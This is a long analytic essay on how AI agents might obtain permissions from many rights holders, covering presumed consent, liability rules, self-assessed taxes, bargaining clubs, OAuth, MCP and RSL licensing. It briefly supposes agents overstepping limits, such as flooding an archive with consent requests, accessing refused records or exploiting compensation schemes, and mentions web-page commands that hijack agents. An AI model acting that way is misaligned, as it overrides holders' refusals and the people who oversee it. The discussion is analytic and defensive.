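American drug regulation partly treats silence as consent. A company can begin a clinical trial thirty days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. The trial also needs an ethics board's explicit approval.

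Suppose that half of the refusals in the five-holder example are unanswered messages. If silence counts as consent, each holder objects only 10 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody objects is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, compared with 33 per cent when silence blocks the project. This rule doesn't overrule anyone who said no. With twenty holders, however, the chance that nobody objects is only 12 per cent.

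The obvious abuse is to send a notice that nobody will read. Extended collective licences carry the same risk, as France's scheme for out-of-print books showed. AI agents could make this abuse much easier. An agent could send a small archive thousands of requests, each with its own deadline, faster than staff could answer them. The archive might then install software that objects to everything, which would bring back the vetoes. Charging for each request would discourage mass requests but also deter some honest applicants.

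Presumed consent, which treats silence as a yes, is most defensible when a mistaken yes does little harm or can be reversed. A haulier who ignores a request for routine delivery records probably doesn't mind sharing them. But a patient who doesn't answer a letter about her genetic data may have moved house or be too ill to reply, and if the data is shared against her wishes, nobody can make the recipients forget what they have read.

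### Paying instead of asking

In a 1972 article, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed contrasted two ways of protecting a right. Under a property rule, a user needs the owner's consent and must pay a price she accepts. A liability rule replaces her consent with a price set by a court or another authority. Calabresi and Melamed thought a liability rule could be justified where bargaining was impossible, for example when a factory's smoke harms thousands of people.

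A compulsory licence applies this idea to copyright. In the United States, once a songwriter has allowed one recording of a song to be released, other musicians may record their own versions without the songwriter's consent, as long as they give notice and pay the official rate. This is the licence whose two-cent fee Congress left unchanged for almost seventy years.

The weakness is that the authority may get the price wrong. Suppose a court set a price of $10,000 for each of the five food-safety datasets because sharing usually costs about that much. If sharing would actually cost the retailer $70,000, the researcher would pay $50,000 for data worth $100,000 to her, while the five companies would lose $110,000 in total before payment. She would gain $50,000, and the retailer would be $60,000 worse off after being paid. The project would go ahead, although the retailer's veto would rightly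 have stopped it. A user who knows that a court undervalues something can deliberately exploit the rule.

Such mistakes alone do not justify keeping the veto, because vetoes also cause losses. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that a liability rule can do better than a property rule, even when only two parties are involved and they can bargain, if the court's valuations are right on average. According to Posner and Weyl's *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* (2016), Kaplow and Shavell also warned that the valuations may be wrong on average, since both parties may know things the court does not. With many holders, some errors may cancel out in the total, but a holder who is underpaid still loses.

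Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed letting the owner buy the right back. In their example, a factory that wants to pollute a neighbouring laundry offers to pay the laundry's expected loss, and the laundry can stop it by paying a higher set amount. If the retailer could keep its records private for $30,000, it would pay if its loss would otherwise be $70,000, but not if it would be $10,000. Its choice would show whether its loss exceeded $30,000, which the court could not observe. But the retailer would be paying to keep its own records private, and it would have to decide before anyone copied them. Posner and Weyl add that courts would still have to set the prices, and that owners might make their property less attractive to potential takers.

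### Neighbours who vote on a sale

Heller and Hills (2008), in *Land Assembly Districts*, proposed moving the veto from each landowner to the neighbourhood. Their plan is for cases where the only reason to force a sale is that the land is divided among too many people. The owners would belong to a district structured like a condominium and would decide together whether to accept a developer's offer to the district. If they accepted, all the land would be sold and they would share the proceeds; otherwise the project would stop.

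Unlike a simple threshold, a district gives the developer a single seller to negotiate with, which removes price stacking. Hidden figures can still prevent a deal, but they are less likely to do so between two parties than among twenty. Heller sees corporations, partnerships and condominiums as similar devices, since each gives several owners a structure for making decisions about something they share.

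A majority vote counts owners but ignores how much each would lose. Suppose a project is worth $160,000 to a developer, who offers five owners $30,000 each. If three would lose $10,000 each and two would lose $90,000 each, the majority accepts, although the owners' total loss is $210,000. If three would lose $40,000 each and two would lose nothing, the majority refuses, although the total loss is only $120,000. Raising the offer would not help, because the developer could pay each owner at most $32,000 without losing money. Unequal payments could save the deal, but the owners would have to settle who deserves more.

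A developer could also quietly buy three of the five plots and use their votes to force the sale of the other two to itself at a low price. Giving each owner one vote, however many plots she holds, makes this harder. *Direct Voting by Property Owners* recommends this rule, and would limit votes to issues where the stakes are high and similar for every owner and outsiders are hardly affected. A row of similar houses meets those conditions better than the food-safety datasets do, because the retailer's stake may be seven times the grower's, and the suppliers whose prices appear in its records would have no vote.

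The closest practical example is land readjustment, in which a large majority of owners can approve pooling the plots and redrawing the boundaries. Each owner usually gets back a smaller plot that is worth more because it has better roads and services. According to the Cato Institute's *reassembling fragmented land*, several dozen countries have used the method. Frankfurt adopted it around 1900, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan used it on a much larger scale to rebuild their cities after the Second World War. Owners keep a stake in the result, so they have less to fear from a low price. Companies that pool data could copy this by giving every contributor access to the combined dataset.

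### A price at which the holder must sell

In 1965, the economist Arnold Harberger proposed a rule meant to get an honest price from the holder herself. She names a price for her property and pays a regular fee, set as a percentage of that price. She must sell to anyone who offers that price. The tax on declared prices in the land-assembly experiments followed this rule.

Suppose that a buyer's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, that the property is worth v to its holder, and that the fee rate is t. If she names a price p, she sells with a probability of 1 − p and otherwise keeps something worth v. She owes the fee, tp, either way. On average she therefore ends up with

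p(1 − p) + vp − tp.

This is largest where 1 − 2p + v − t = 0, which gives

p = (1 + v − t)/2.

The table shows the price she names at different fee rates.

| Value to the holder | Price with no fee | Price with a fee of 0.3 | Price with a fee of 0.6 | Fee at which she is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.2 |

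With no fee, every holder asks for more than the property is worth to her. With a fee of 0.6, the holder in the middle row names her true value, but the holder in the bottom row names a price of only 0.60 for property she values at 0.80. She could then lose it to a buyer who values it at 0.65.

Weyl and Zhang (2016) prove a more general version in *Ownership of the Means of Production*. A holder names her true value only if the fee rate equals the chance that somebody will buy at that price. At a fee rate of 0.6, the middle holder in effect sells 60 per cent of her property to buyers and buys 60 per cent back from the government at the same price, so she gains nothing by changing the price. Since holders value their property differently, no single rate leads all of them to name their true values.

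High fees also discourage people from improving what they own. Posner and Weyl imagine an owner who could spend $75,000 to raise an asset's value from $100,000 to $200,000. A 30 per cent fee would take $30,000 of the increase, leaving her with less than she spent. At 10 per cent she would keep $90,000 and make the investment. Weyl and Zhang therefore favour a fee well below the rate that would make holders honest, and find that about 2.5 per cent a year works well for a wide range of assets. A few months before, Posner and Weyl had given a figure of 5 to 10 per cent based on an earlier version of the same research, so the recommended fee is sensitive to the assumptions behind it.

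Weyl and Zhang later replaced the named price with an auction in *Depreciating Licenses* (2021). Each year the authority takes back a share of every licence, and the holder must either outbid other users for that share or sell them the rest. The auction avoids relying on the holder's valuation alone, but moving property to better users still conflicts with rewarding investment.

#### From one holder to five

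The formula describes one holder selling one thing, so it does not show that self-assessed prices would work when five holders can each block a sale. Suppose five holders each value their own part at 0.1, and a buyer's value for the complete set is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If all this is common knowledge and the fee is 0.2, each holder's best price is (1 + 0.1 − 0.2)/6, or 0.15. The five prices total 0.75, while a single owner who valued the whole set at 0.5 would charge 0.65. The fee reduces price stacking without removing it, and real holders would also have to guess one another's prices.

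Posner and Weyl describe a related problem with a three-panel painting. Each panel is worth $1 million to its owner on its own, but the set is worth $10 million. She would need $9 million to make up for losing any one panel, but pricing each one at $9 million would turn away a buyer who would pay $11 million for the set. They would let her list the painting as a single item. Five separate owners could do that only if they had already agreed to act together.

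#### Self-assessed prices in practice

arpitrage's *A Harberger Tax on Patents* describes an early version run by the kings of Denmark. Ships passing through the Danish strait declared the value of their cargo and paid a tax on it, and the king could buy the cargo at the declared price. Taiwan applied the same principle to land from 1954 to 1977, and Chang's *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation* found that most landowners declared low values. The formula suggests they did so because only the government could force a sale, so owners who expected it to leave their land alone could declare less to save on tax.

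Laboratory evidence is also mixed. In the 2022 experiments by DeSantis and colleagues, the benefits of the tax were doubtful, but groups assembled land markedly more often than in earlier studies where buyers faced costly delays or spending limits.

The rule is a poor fit for most of the permissions an AI agent needs. Posner and Weyl say they do not intend it for intellectual property, where incentives are more complicated, although arpitrage would apply it to patents. The rule also invites hostile purchases, since a company could buy the data a rival depends on. If it covered personal records, patients would have to pay every year to keep their medical history private, and those who could not afford to set a high price would lose their privacy first.

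### Does Krier's bargaining club make people honest?

Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club to deal with a homeowner who demands an absurd price. Each member privately enters the lowest amount she would accept. Software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer, and if the developer accepts, every member receives the same "common clearing price". Krier argues that honesty is the best strategy, because a member who exaggerates risks losing the deal and cannot increase her own payment.

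The second part of that argument fails when the developer needs every member. A common price that satisfies all of them must be at least as high as the highest minimum entered. The member who enters that figure therefore sets the price for everyone, including herself, although most exaggerations would still change nothing. If a member's true minimum is c, and the most the developer would pay per member is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, her best entry is (1 + c)/2, whatever the others enter. A lone owner who paid no fee would name the same price. For example, a member who would accept 0.4 should enter 0.7.

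Many deals would fail even if every member were completely honest about their minimum. In the example of the project worth 4, the developer can pay five members at most 0.8 each. All five minimums are below 0.8 in only 33 per cent of cases, so the club does exactly as well as an agent that offers everybody 0.8.

The club does help with price stacking. If the five sellers of parking permits formed a club, their best entries would add up to 1/2 instead of 5/6. A single owner would also choose a price of 1/2.

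Krier's claim about honesty can also be true if the developer has a spare plot. Suppose the developer needs any four of five similar plots, and the software pays each of the four members who enter the lowest minimums the amount entered by the fifth. None of the four can raise her own payment by exaggerating her minimum, and if she exaggerates too much, she loses her place to the fifth. Members have a reason to be honest because they compete for places, but holders of true vetoes face no such competition.

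American homeowners have run a simpler kind of club without software. In the "assemblages" that Reason's *All or Nothing at All* (1989) describes, residents who were keen to sell got their neighbours to make binding commitments to sell at a set price, then offered the whole tract to developers. In one case, the sellers' attorney estimated that they received about five times what their homes would have fetched separately. A neighbour who sees a fixed price only has to say yes or no, so she gains little by misstating her minimum. But the land was worth far more to developers than to residents, which left enough money to satisfy even reluctant owners. Many projects for which an agent needs consent will have thinner margins.

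### Making refusal expensive

Krier would also penalise members who repeatedly make extreme demands, either by reducing their voting weight or by charging them a percentage of the price they claim. A homeowner who asks $10 million for her home would pay tax on that amount. This is another tax on a self-assessed price, and its rate is just as hard to choose. It also needs the duty to sell at the declared price, or she could declare a low value to the tax office and still refuse every offer.

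His stronger remedy is to make any group that vetoes a project reimburse those who lose from the veto. In the food-safety example, the researcher and the other four companies would gain a total of $60,000 if the retailer shared its records for nothing. A retailer that had to pay $60,000 for refusing would rightly share its records if sharing cost it $10,000, and rightly refuse if sharing cost it $70,000.

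But the retailer with the sensitive records would pay $60,000 for a justified refusal, and the researcher would get part of that money without doing any research. An unscrupulous agent could propose projects to companies that were sure to refuse, exaggerate each project's value and collect the compensation. Krier expects agents to quantify these losses, but they would also need a way to verify them, which is as difficult as verifying a holder's costs.

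Krier acknowledges that a society must first decide who starts with which right, and that this decision affects who ends up richer. Charging for a veto changes those starting rights. A charge is easier to defend when neighbours block housing that many other people need than when a patient refuses to release her records.

DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018) tested a milder penalty in the laboratory. When a landowner rejected an offer, the tax authority raised the land's taxable value to the amount of the offer. Successful assembly increased by almost 60 per cent relative to a control group. Owners held out just as often but for smaller amounts. The gains from trade were 22.1 per cent higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

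### How software combines several owners' rules

Computer systems apply rules of this kind when several people control the same file or database. XACML, a widely used standard for writing access policies, lets an administrator choose how to combine the decisions of different policies. The "deny-overrides" option blocks a request if any policy denies it, even if every other policy permits it, while "permit-overrides" allows a request if any policy permits it.

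Deny-overrides therefore gives each owner a veto. Permit-overrides lets any one owner approve for everyone, which risks too many approvals. Buchanan and Tullock illustrate this with a town where any resident can order road repairs at public expense. Each resident gets the full benefit of a better street but pays only a fraction of the cost, so the town repairs too many roads. Similarly, if any one of five data owners could release the combined records, the owner with the least to lose would in practice decide for the rest.

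An administrator also has to decide what happens when a policy neither permits nor denies a request. The "deny-unless-permit" rule refuses the request, while "permit-unless-deny" allows it. This choice can matter as much as anything the owners write in their policies, and many owners may never know which rule applies to their data.

Combining rules work well inside one organisation, where an administrator has authority over all the policies. They help much less when an agent needs data from five companies, each with its own system. The researcher cannot switch the retailer's system to permit-overrides, and a four-to-one vote for access would not open the retailer's database. The companies would still have to agree to a common rule and give some system the power to enforce it.

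### Rules that nobody can satisfy

A workflow can be impossible to complete even when nobody objects to it. Suppose a hospital's agent needs one employee to request a set of records, another to check the request for privacy and another to release the data. To prevent fraud, the hospital requires a different person for each step. If only Ana and Ben are authorised to perform these steps, the hospital cannot complete the task, even though both are willing and authorised to perform all three.

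Computer scientists call the general question the workflow satisfiability problem. The problem is to determine whether authorised people can be assigned to every step without breaking a rule, such as one requiring different people for two particular steps. A small case is easy to check by hand, but ten steps with twenty people authorised for each allow about ten trillion possible assignments (20¹⁰).

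A clever program does not have to try them all, but the problem is still hard because it includes graph colouring, the puzzle of colouring the points of a network from a limited set of colours so that no two connected points share a colour. Each step is a point, each employee is a colour, and each rule that two steps need different people is a connection. A method that quickly solved every workflow would therefore quickly solve every colouring puzzle. Graph colouring is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

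Most real workflows are easier to check. For common kinds of rule, programs exist whose running time grows rapidly with the number of steps but only modestly with the number of employees, so a hospital with thousands of staff and a dozen steps can often get an answer in a reasonable time. The check is worth running before an agent asks anyone for consent, because the order of approvals can create a dead end. If only Ben can release the data and he has already signed the privacy check, the agent is stuck, even though a colleague could have signed that check instead.

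The five companies in the food-safety example might not be able to run such a check, because it requires a list of who may approve what, and a company may treat its internal approval rules as confidential. Even a complete list would show only that people with the authority to approve exist, and any of them could still refuse.

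## What do current permission systems for AI agents solve?

Before an agent can benefit from a voting rule or a shared licence, it has to find the holders and ask them for permission. Clearing one permission involves six tasks: finding the holder, proving whom the agent acts for, asking, agreeing a price, recording the consent, and letting the holder withdraw it later. Software developers have built several systems that help with these tasks, mostly by adapting older web technology, but none of the main ones performs all six.

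| System | What it does | Tasks it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens, as used in the Model Context Protocol | Let an agent use an account or database within set limits | Asking, recording, withdrawing |
| Authenticated delegation | Shows a website which person an agent acts for | Proving the principal |
| Signed payment mandates | Show a seller what a customer agreed to buy | Proving the principal, recording |
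| Signed web requests | Show a website which company runs a visiting agent | Part of proving the principal |
| AI preferences | Let a site state in advance whether it allows a use | Asking |
| Really Simple Licensing | Publishes licence terms and issues licences | Finding, asking, pricing, recording, withdrawing |
| Payment per visit | Charges a program for each page it requests | Pricing |

Making it easier to ask for permission is enough when asking is the main obstacle, as it was with the Klondike parcels. It helps much less when holders still refuse or charge too much. A system does more to prevent gridlock if it reduces the number of parties who can stop a project.

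### Access to accounts and tools

An access token is a string of characters that a server accepts in place of a password. Websites have long issued tokens under a standard called OAuth, which lets people, for example, connect a calendar app to an email account without giving the app their password. Each token has a scope, a list of permitted actions, which might let an app read files but not change them.

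The Model Context Protocol applies OAuth to AI agents. Anthropic released the protocol in 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to tools and data, and later handed it to an industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the current steps. An agent asks a company's server for data and receives an error message showing where to apply and which scope it needs. The agent then opens a browser window in which the user approves the request. An authorisation server issues a token, which the agent attaches to every later request.

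In the food-safety example, the protocol would work well if the researcher already had accounts that let her see the records at all five companies. But if the retailer has never given her access, she has none to delegate to her agent. The protocol helps people share access they already have, so it does not remove the retailer's veto.

Approval from one company doesn't carry over to the next either. A server may accept only tokens issued for its own use. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has also explicitly barred agents from reusing their credentials with a different authorisation server. If each of the five companies ran its own authorisation server, the researcher's agent would need five registrations and five approvals. This is inconvenient, but the restrictions stop a thief who steals the haulier's token from using it to open the retailer's database. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*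 (Tabata, 2026) credits the July changes with making such mix-ups less likely, but notes that they contain no fundamentally new ideas about authorisation.

Tokens can do more inside a single organisation. rohitraj.tech's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes an extension from June 2026 that lets an employer's login system approve a whole list of servers when an employee signs in. If each department guards a shared database, the employer could use the extension to settle access for everyone at once, which would remove vetoes. Like the rules that combine access policies, this only works when one organisation has authority over everyone involved.

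### Showing who sent the agent

A company may want to know who is behind a request before answering it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth with three linked credentials. One identifies the user, another the agent, and the third records what the user has authorised the agent to do. The retailer could then check that a request came from the researcher and not from a competitor using her name.

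Signed payment mandates do something similar for purchases. Google and partners published one design, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. The office worker who wants a desk could sign a mandate to buy one for up to $300 and leave the agent to choose. If she were present at the checkout, she would sign for the exact item and price. The signed mandate would give the shop evidence if she later denied placing the order, and give her evidence if the agent overspent. However, a mandate does not oblige a shop to sell, so Amazon could still turn the agent away.

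Web Bot Auth, a draft standard, identifies the company that runs an agent. The company signs each web request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key. Amazon complained that Meta's Muse did not identify itself. A signature would resolve that complaint and also let Amazon block Muse more reliably.

Identification can lead to more refusals or fewer, depending on what sites want to keep out. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports on the robots.txt files of about 500 publishers. Of these, 37.5 per cent blocked ClaudeBot, which collects training data for Anthropic, but only 18.3 per cent blocked Claude-User, which fetches pages when a person asks Claude about them. For OpenAI's equivalent programs, the figures were 38.1 and 24.8 per cent.

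Some publishers apparently object to training but not to a reader's assistant, so an agent that identifies itself can benefit. The gap may also exist because publishers copied old lists that lacked the newer names. Robots.txt relies on the name a program gives, which any program can fake. A site that can check signatures has less reason to block every agent to stop a few impostors.

### Stating preferences in advance

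A site can also publish its preferences before anyone asks for permission. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a common way to do this. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft from August, defines two uses that a site may allow or disallow: AI training and search. If the site doesn't mention a use, its preference for that use is "unknown".

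An agent that reads an article to answer someone's question fits neither category, because it isn't training a model and the draft's definition of search excludes summaries. The site's preference is therefore unknown, and the draft doesn't specify whether the agent should go ahead.

When several parties state preferences about the same work, one "disallow" outweighs any number of "allows". This is the deny-overrides rule from access-control software, and it preserves every party's veto. A separate contract can override the stated preference, but somebody has to negotiate it.

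The preferences are also not binding on their own. Keller and Thomson write that a recipient "has a choice whether to follow those preferences". According to notes from the IETF working group, members failed to agree on an earlier version, so the chairs cut it to the least contentious terms. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* gave August 2026 as the target for a proposed standard, but the group still had not reached consensus on that month's draft.

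IPTC found at least ten other ways for publishers to refuse AI training, and a site's signals often don't match. Of 194 sites that blocked OpenAI's training crawler, only 4 per cent had also posted tdmrep.json, a file that lets a site reserve its rights under European copyright law.

A publisher can refuse any number of AI programs by listing them in a file, which takes almost no effort. About half of the sites blocked none of the 63 AI programs that IPTC tracked, but 24 per cent blocked more than twenty. Technology that makes it easier to ask for permission can also make it easier to refuse, so it will not always lead to more agreements.

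### Buying licences for five datasets

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) covers more of the six tasks than the other systems. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) defines a standard format for websites' licence terms and a way for agents to obtain a licence automatically. Its editors include staff from Yahoo, Condé Nast and Ziff Davis.

Suppose the five food companies all offer their records under RSL. The researcher's agent starts with the haulier, which charges $12,000.

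1. The agent requests the haulier's robots.txt file. The reply contains the address of a licence file.
2. The agent requests the licence file. It permits the use of the delivery records as input to an AI model, for a single payment of $12,000, and gives the address of a licence server.
3. The agent's operator registers with the licence server and receives an ID and a secret. RSL leaves the details of registration and billing to each server.
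4. The agent sends the server its ID and secret, the address of the records and the licence terms it wants. Once the server has approved the request and taken payment, it returns a licence token.
5. The agent requests the records from the haulier's website and attaches the token.
6. The website sends the token to the licence server, which confirms that it is valid and covers those records.
7. The website sends the records to the agent.

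If the haulier has encrypted the records, the agent also has to request a key. It then repeats the process with the other four companies. After registration, the whole exchange could take seconds.

The first two steps are free, so a careful agent would read all five licence files before buying anything. If the prices totalled more than $100,000, or the retailer prohibited all AI use, the researcher would find out before spending any money.

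The risk of holdout remains. The specification has messages for obtaining a licence, checking it and requesting a key, but none that makes the haulier's licence conditional on the retailer's. The retailer could publish a reasonable price and still refuse at step 4, after the agent had paid everyone else. RSL also allows terms tailored to a particular request, so the retailer could charge more when a buyer seemed to need its records badly. The researcher would need a separate contingent contract to protect herself.

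The licence request also has no field for the researcher, though it identifies the agent's software. A company can limit a licence to non-commercial or educational users, but the request contains no proof that the researcher is one. Authenticated delegation could supply this proof if the two systems were combined.

#### Finding the real owner

With RSL, an agent can also find the party that controls a website more easily than the party that owns a work displayed there. If a magazine's site displays a freelance photographer's picture, the photographer may own the right to license it. An RSL file can name the copyright owner, but the agent has to trust whoever wrote the file. Similarly, Keller and Thomson warn that a preference in robots.txt shows only that the server sent it.

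Makridis and Ammons (2025), in *Governing the large language model commons*, consider the cost of identifying and paying owners a leading obstacle to licensing works for AI. They propose recording ownership on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, and attaching licences that carry out their terms automatically. They acknowledge that enforcement would remain a major gap. The ledger would also preserve false claims of ownership, so someone would still have to check who made each work.

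### Cheaper requests or fewer vetoes?

The strongest argument for these systems is that many refusals happen because granting permission is too much trouble. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, argues that AI is "collapsing" transaction costs, much as Shahidi and colleagues predict. In *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, the RSL Collective, which maintains the standard, told a House of Lords committee that robots.txt forces publishers to choose between allowing access and blocking it. If publishers could set a price instead, they may not need to block anyone.

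If published terms turned every unanswered message into an acceptance, they would raise the five-holder project's chance of success from 33 to 59 per cent, as much as presumed consent did. Every holder would keep their veto and, unlike under presumed consent, each would actually have said yes.

Payment per visit applies this approach to very small deals. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a service that answers a crawler's request with a price. The crawler can agree to pay and repeat its request, and Cloudflare passes the money to the site. One example in the RSL specification charges 1.5 cents a page, so an agent could read a thousand pages for $15. A photographer with a few hundred pictures could earn something from them without negotiating.

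Competition should keep such prices low for pages that an agent can replace. But when an agent needs every page, the separate prices add up as they did in the car park. Automatic payment makes the total easier to pay but doesn't reduce it.

Of all these tools, RSL's shared licences come closest to reducing the number of vetoes. Different websites can cite the same standard licence, and an agent that accepts it gains access to all of them. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that the RSL Collective, now becoming the Internet Licensing Collective, sells a blanket licence that works this way. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the collective as a non-profit led by publishers. It started with more than 3,000 media brands, according to *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde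 des Lizenzkollektivs ILC* (Seyfferth, 2026).

Yahoo can now use the members' content in its AI search engine, Scout, without approaching each one. Since Yahoo also helped to write RSL, its purchase is weak evidence that other AI companies will follow. The vetoes disappeared because the publishers agreed to license together, and RSL made that agreement easier to carry out. The five food companies could also adopt a shared licence, but all five would have to agree to it first.

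#### Support on paper and in practice

Organisations have endorsed RSL much faster than they have adopted it. When version 1.0 appeared in December 2025, the RSL Technical Steering Committee counted more than 1,500 endorsements. Yet IPTC's *RSL — License* found an RSL licence in the robots.txt files of only 2 of 502 publishers, *Bild* and *The Guardian*. Sites can put the licence elsewhere, so the count may be too low, but it suggests that few large publishers had adopted RSL by mid-2026.

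Enforcement is another weakness. Digiday reported earlier that such licensing standards work only if AI companies honour them. Records behind a login are easy to protect, but a program that ignores the licence file can often still read open web pages. Some publishers have turned to contract law instead. Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*, reports that they are adding "search-only" terms to their sites and plan to sue AI companies that do not pay the resulting bills.

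Publishers are also in a weak position to shape the standards. One industry figure told the Reuters Institute that publishers are fragmented, while the other side of the market is "a handful of players with endless resources". If each of those companies prefers its own kind of deal, publishers may have to support several systems and lose some of the savings a common standard was meant to bring.

### When one agent passes work to another

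So far, each agent has dealt directly with the holder. But the researcher's agent might give the combined records to an analysis company's agent, which might send the delivery notes to a third agent for translation. The haulier agreed to the first transfer and may know nothing about the others.

#### Permissions that grow

An agent can accumulate permissions even before it passes any on. Under the Model Context Protocol, an agent that needs an extra permission should request it together with all those it has requested before. Suppose an agent has permission to read delivery records and later needs to correct a mistake in one. Its new token allows reading and writing. If it then needs price data, its next token covers all three permissions, even though the agent may never need to write again.

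This saves the user from approving the same permissions repeatedly, which helps in a task that lasts for days. It also lets anyone who tricks or takes over the agent late in the task do more damage. Refresh tokens can prolong the risk because they let an agent obtain new access tokens without asking the user again.

Delegation can also give an agent more access than it needs. If the researcher's agent gave its token to the translation agent, the translation agent could change records and read prices. The protocol rules out one form of this by forbidding servers to pass on the tokens they receive. A more flexible solution is the macaroon, a type of token that Google researchers described in 2014. Anyone holding a macaroon can add restrictions that later holders can't remove. The researcher's agent could add "delivery notes only, until Friday" before giving the token to the translation agent.

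Neither method controls the data after an agent has copied it. The translation agent could keep the delivery notes or send them to someone else without using a token.

#### Withdrawals that stop halfway

The haulier might change its mind after sharing its records. Under RSL, the licence server can then cancel the token, and a website that checks with the server will refuse further downloads. But some websites check tokens themselves, without contacting the server, and may keep accepting a cancelled token. RSL also allows tokens that never expire.

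Changes to the published terms can also take time to reach agents. An agent may rely on the terms for thirty days after reading them, unless the licence file sets a different period. If the haulier banned AI use the day after the agent read its file, the agent could keep following the old terms for almost a month.

The larger problem is the copies that others already hold. Cancelling the token does not delete the records from the analysis company's computers or remove them from the combined dataset. The haulier may not know that the analysis company has the records. European data protection law goes further than the technology by requiring an organisation that erases someone's personal data to tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. To comply, the organisation needs a list of recipients.

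An RSL licence may require an agent to report how it uses the data, which can help create a record of that use. An agent that cannot meet the reporting requirement must treat the use as unlicensed. The reports would still have to cover each later transfer, and the parties would have to report honestly.

Detailed records also create a privacy risk. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop where thirty experts discussed the conflict between keeping such records and protecting privacy. A hospital may need a full record of a medical agent's actions to trace a mistake, but that record could contain intimate details about patients. The experts suggest giving different reviewers access to different parts of the record and deleting routine data sooner than evidence of an incident. They also note that the person supervising an agent may see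 only its final answer, while another company holds the log of the step that went wrong.

#### People nobody asked

The haulier's delivery records might contain its drivers' names and routes, and the retailer's records might reveal its suppliers' prices. The drivers and suppliers don't control either dataset, so the researcher's agent has no reason to contact them. Combining the datasets could reveal where a particular driver was each day, which the haulier may not have considered when it agreed to share its records.

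RSL lets a company declare that it has obtained any consent needed for personal data. This gives the researcher some assurance, but it comes from the haulier rather than the drivers. The same licence can also disclaim liability for any damage from using the data.

The Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity* invites people to register whether AI may use their work or identity. They can allow a use, prohibit it or set conditions. The registry was designed with performers and other creators in mind. A delivery driver would have to know about it to register, and an agent would then have to match the driver's name in a delivery record to the right entry.

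If such registries worked well, they would increase the number of vetoes. A project that needed five consents might need fifty once the agent had found every driver, and some drivers would have good reasons to refuse. The researcher could avoid most of these extra requests by asking the haulier to remove the names before sharing the records, since she needs to trace the food, not the drivers.

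## What should an agent do when a permission is missing, refused or disputed?

Suppose four of the five food companies have agreed to share their records, but the fifth, the retailer, has not replied. The researcher's agent could wait, give up, look for another source, or get into the retailer's records without permission. A permission system can show the agent that it has no token for those records, but it does not settle what the agent should do next.

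A refusal is the simplest case, because someone with the authority to decide has said no. A permission is missing when nobody with that authority has answered. It is disputed when people disagree about whether the agent has it or needs it, as Amazon and Perplexity do. Researchers and developers have suggested general rules for these situations, but the rules often lead to different actions.

### Acting only when everyone has agreed

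The most cautious rule treats missing consent as a refusal. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) argues that, ideally, anyone an action might harm must consent to it. For example, before an agent posts a photograph of its user with friends, it should get the friends' consent.

That works for a photograph, because the friends are few and easy to reach, and Alice loses little if one of them objects. In the food-safety example, the same rule would cover many more parties than the five companies. A farm with contaminated produce could veto the study that would expose it, because it would lose business. A narrower rule would count only parties with a right to refuse, such as the retailer that owns the records, and ignore those who would merely dislike the findings.

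The narrower rule still allows gridlock, because each of the five companies keeps its veto. But under this rule the agent does not have to guess how much the retailer would lose.

### Following a fixed order of authority

A ranking settles conflicts between principals, such as the disagreement over the names of farms, because the agent follows whoever ranks higher.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks the sources of instructions. The late 2025 version puts OpenAI's own basic rules first, then instructions from developers who build on the models, then those from users. Text that a model finds on websites or in files has no authority by default. An agent should also keep to the scope of action agreed with its user and limit side effects.

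Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is less rigid. Anthropic generally gets more trust than operators, and operators get more than users, but an operator cannot turn Claude against users' basic interests. Operators can also divide authority among users, for example by letting one decide on a project's design and another on its budget. Claude should treat instructions from anyone other than Anthropic, operators and users as information. If an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved, and check it when the stakes are high.

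Both documents are mainly about whose instructions count. The retailer has no authority to direct the researcher's agent, but its refusal limits what the agent may use. Agents can easily miss this distinction because developers train them to ignore commands hidden in web pages, which attackers use to hijack them. An agent should ignore a line on the retailer's site that tells it to email the researcher's files to a stranger, but not a line that bans automated access. If it ignores both, it will override refusals without noticing.

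The *Model Spec* and Claude's constitution both restrict what an agent may do to get around a rights holder's refusal, though neither gives rights holders a formal veto. The *Model Spec* requires models to respect the law and creators' rights. Under the constitution, Claude should be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard or boundary does not apply. If it cannot finish a task without subverting a safeguard or boundary, it should report that it cannot finish.

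### Weighing everyone's interests

An agent could instead choose the action that does the most good for everyone involved. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the choice facing an agent with N principals as finding the action a that gives the largest value of

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a), with n = N,

where a must belong to a set of allowed actions, F. U₁ measures how good the action is for the first principal, and w₁ is the weight that the agent gives to that principal's interests.

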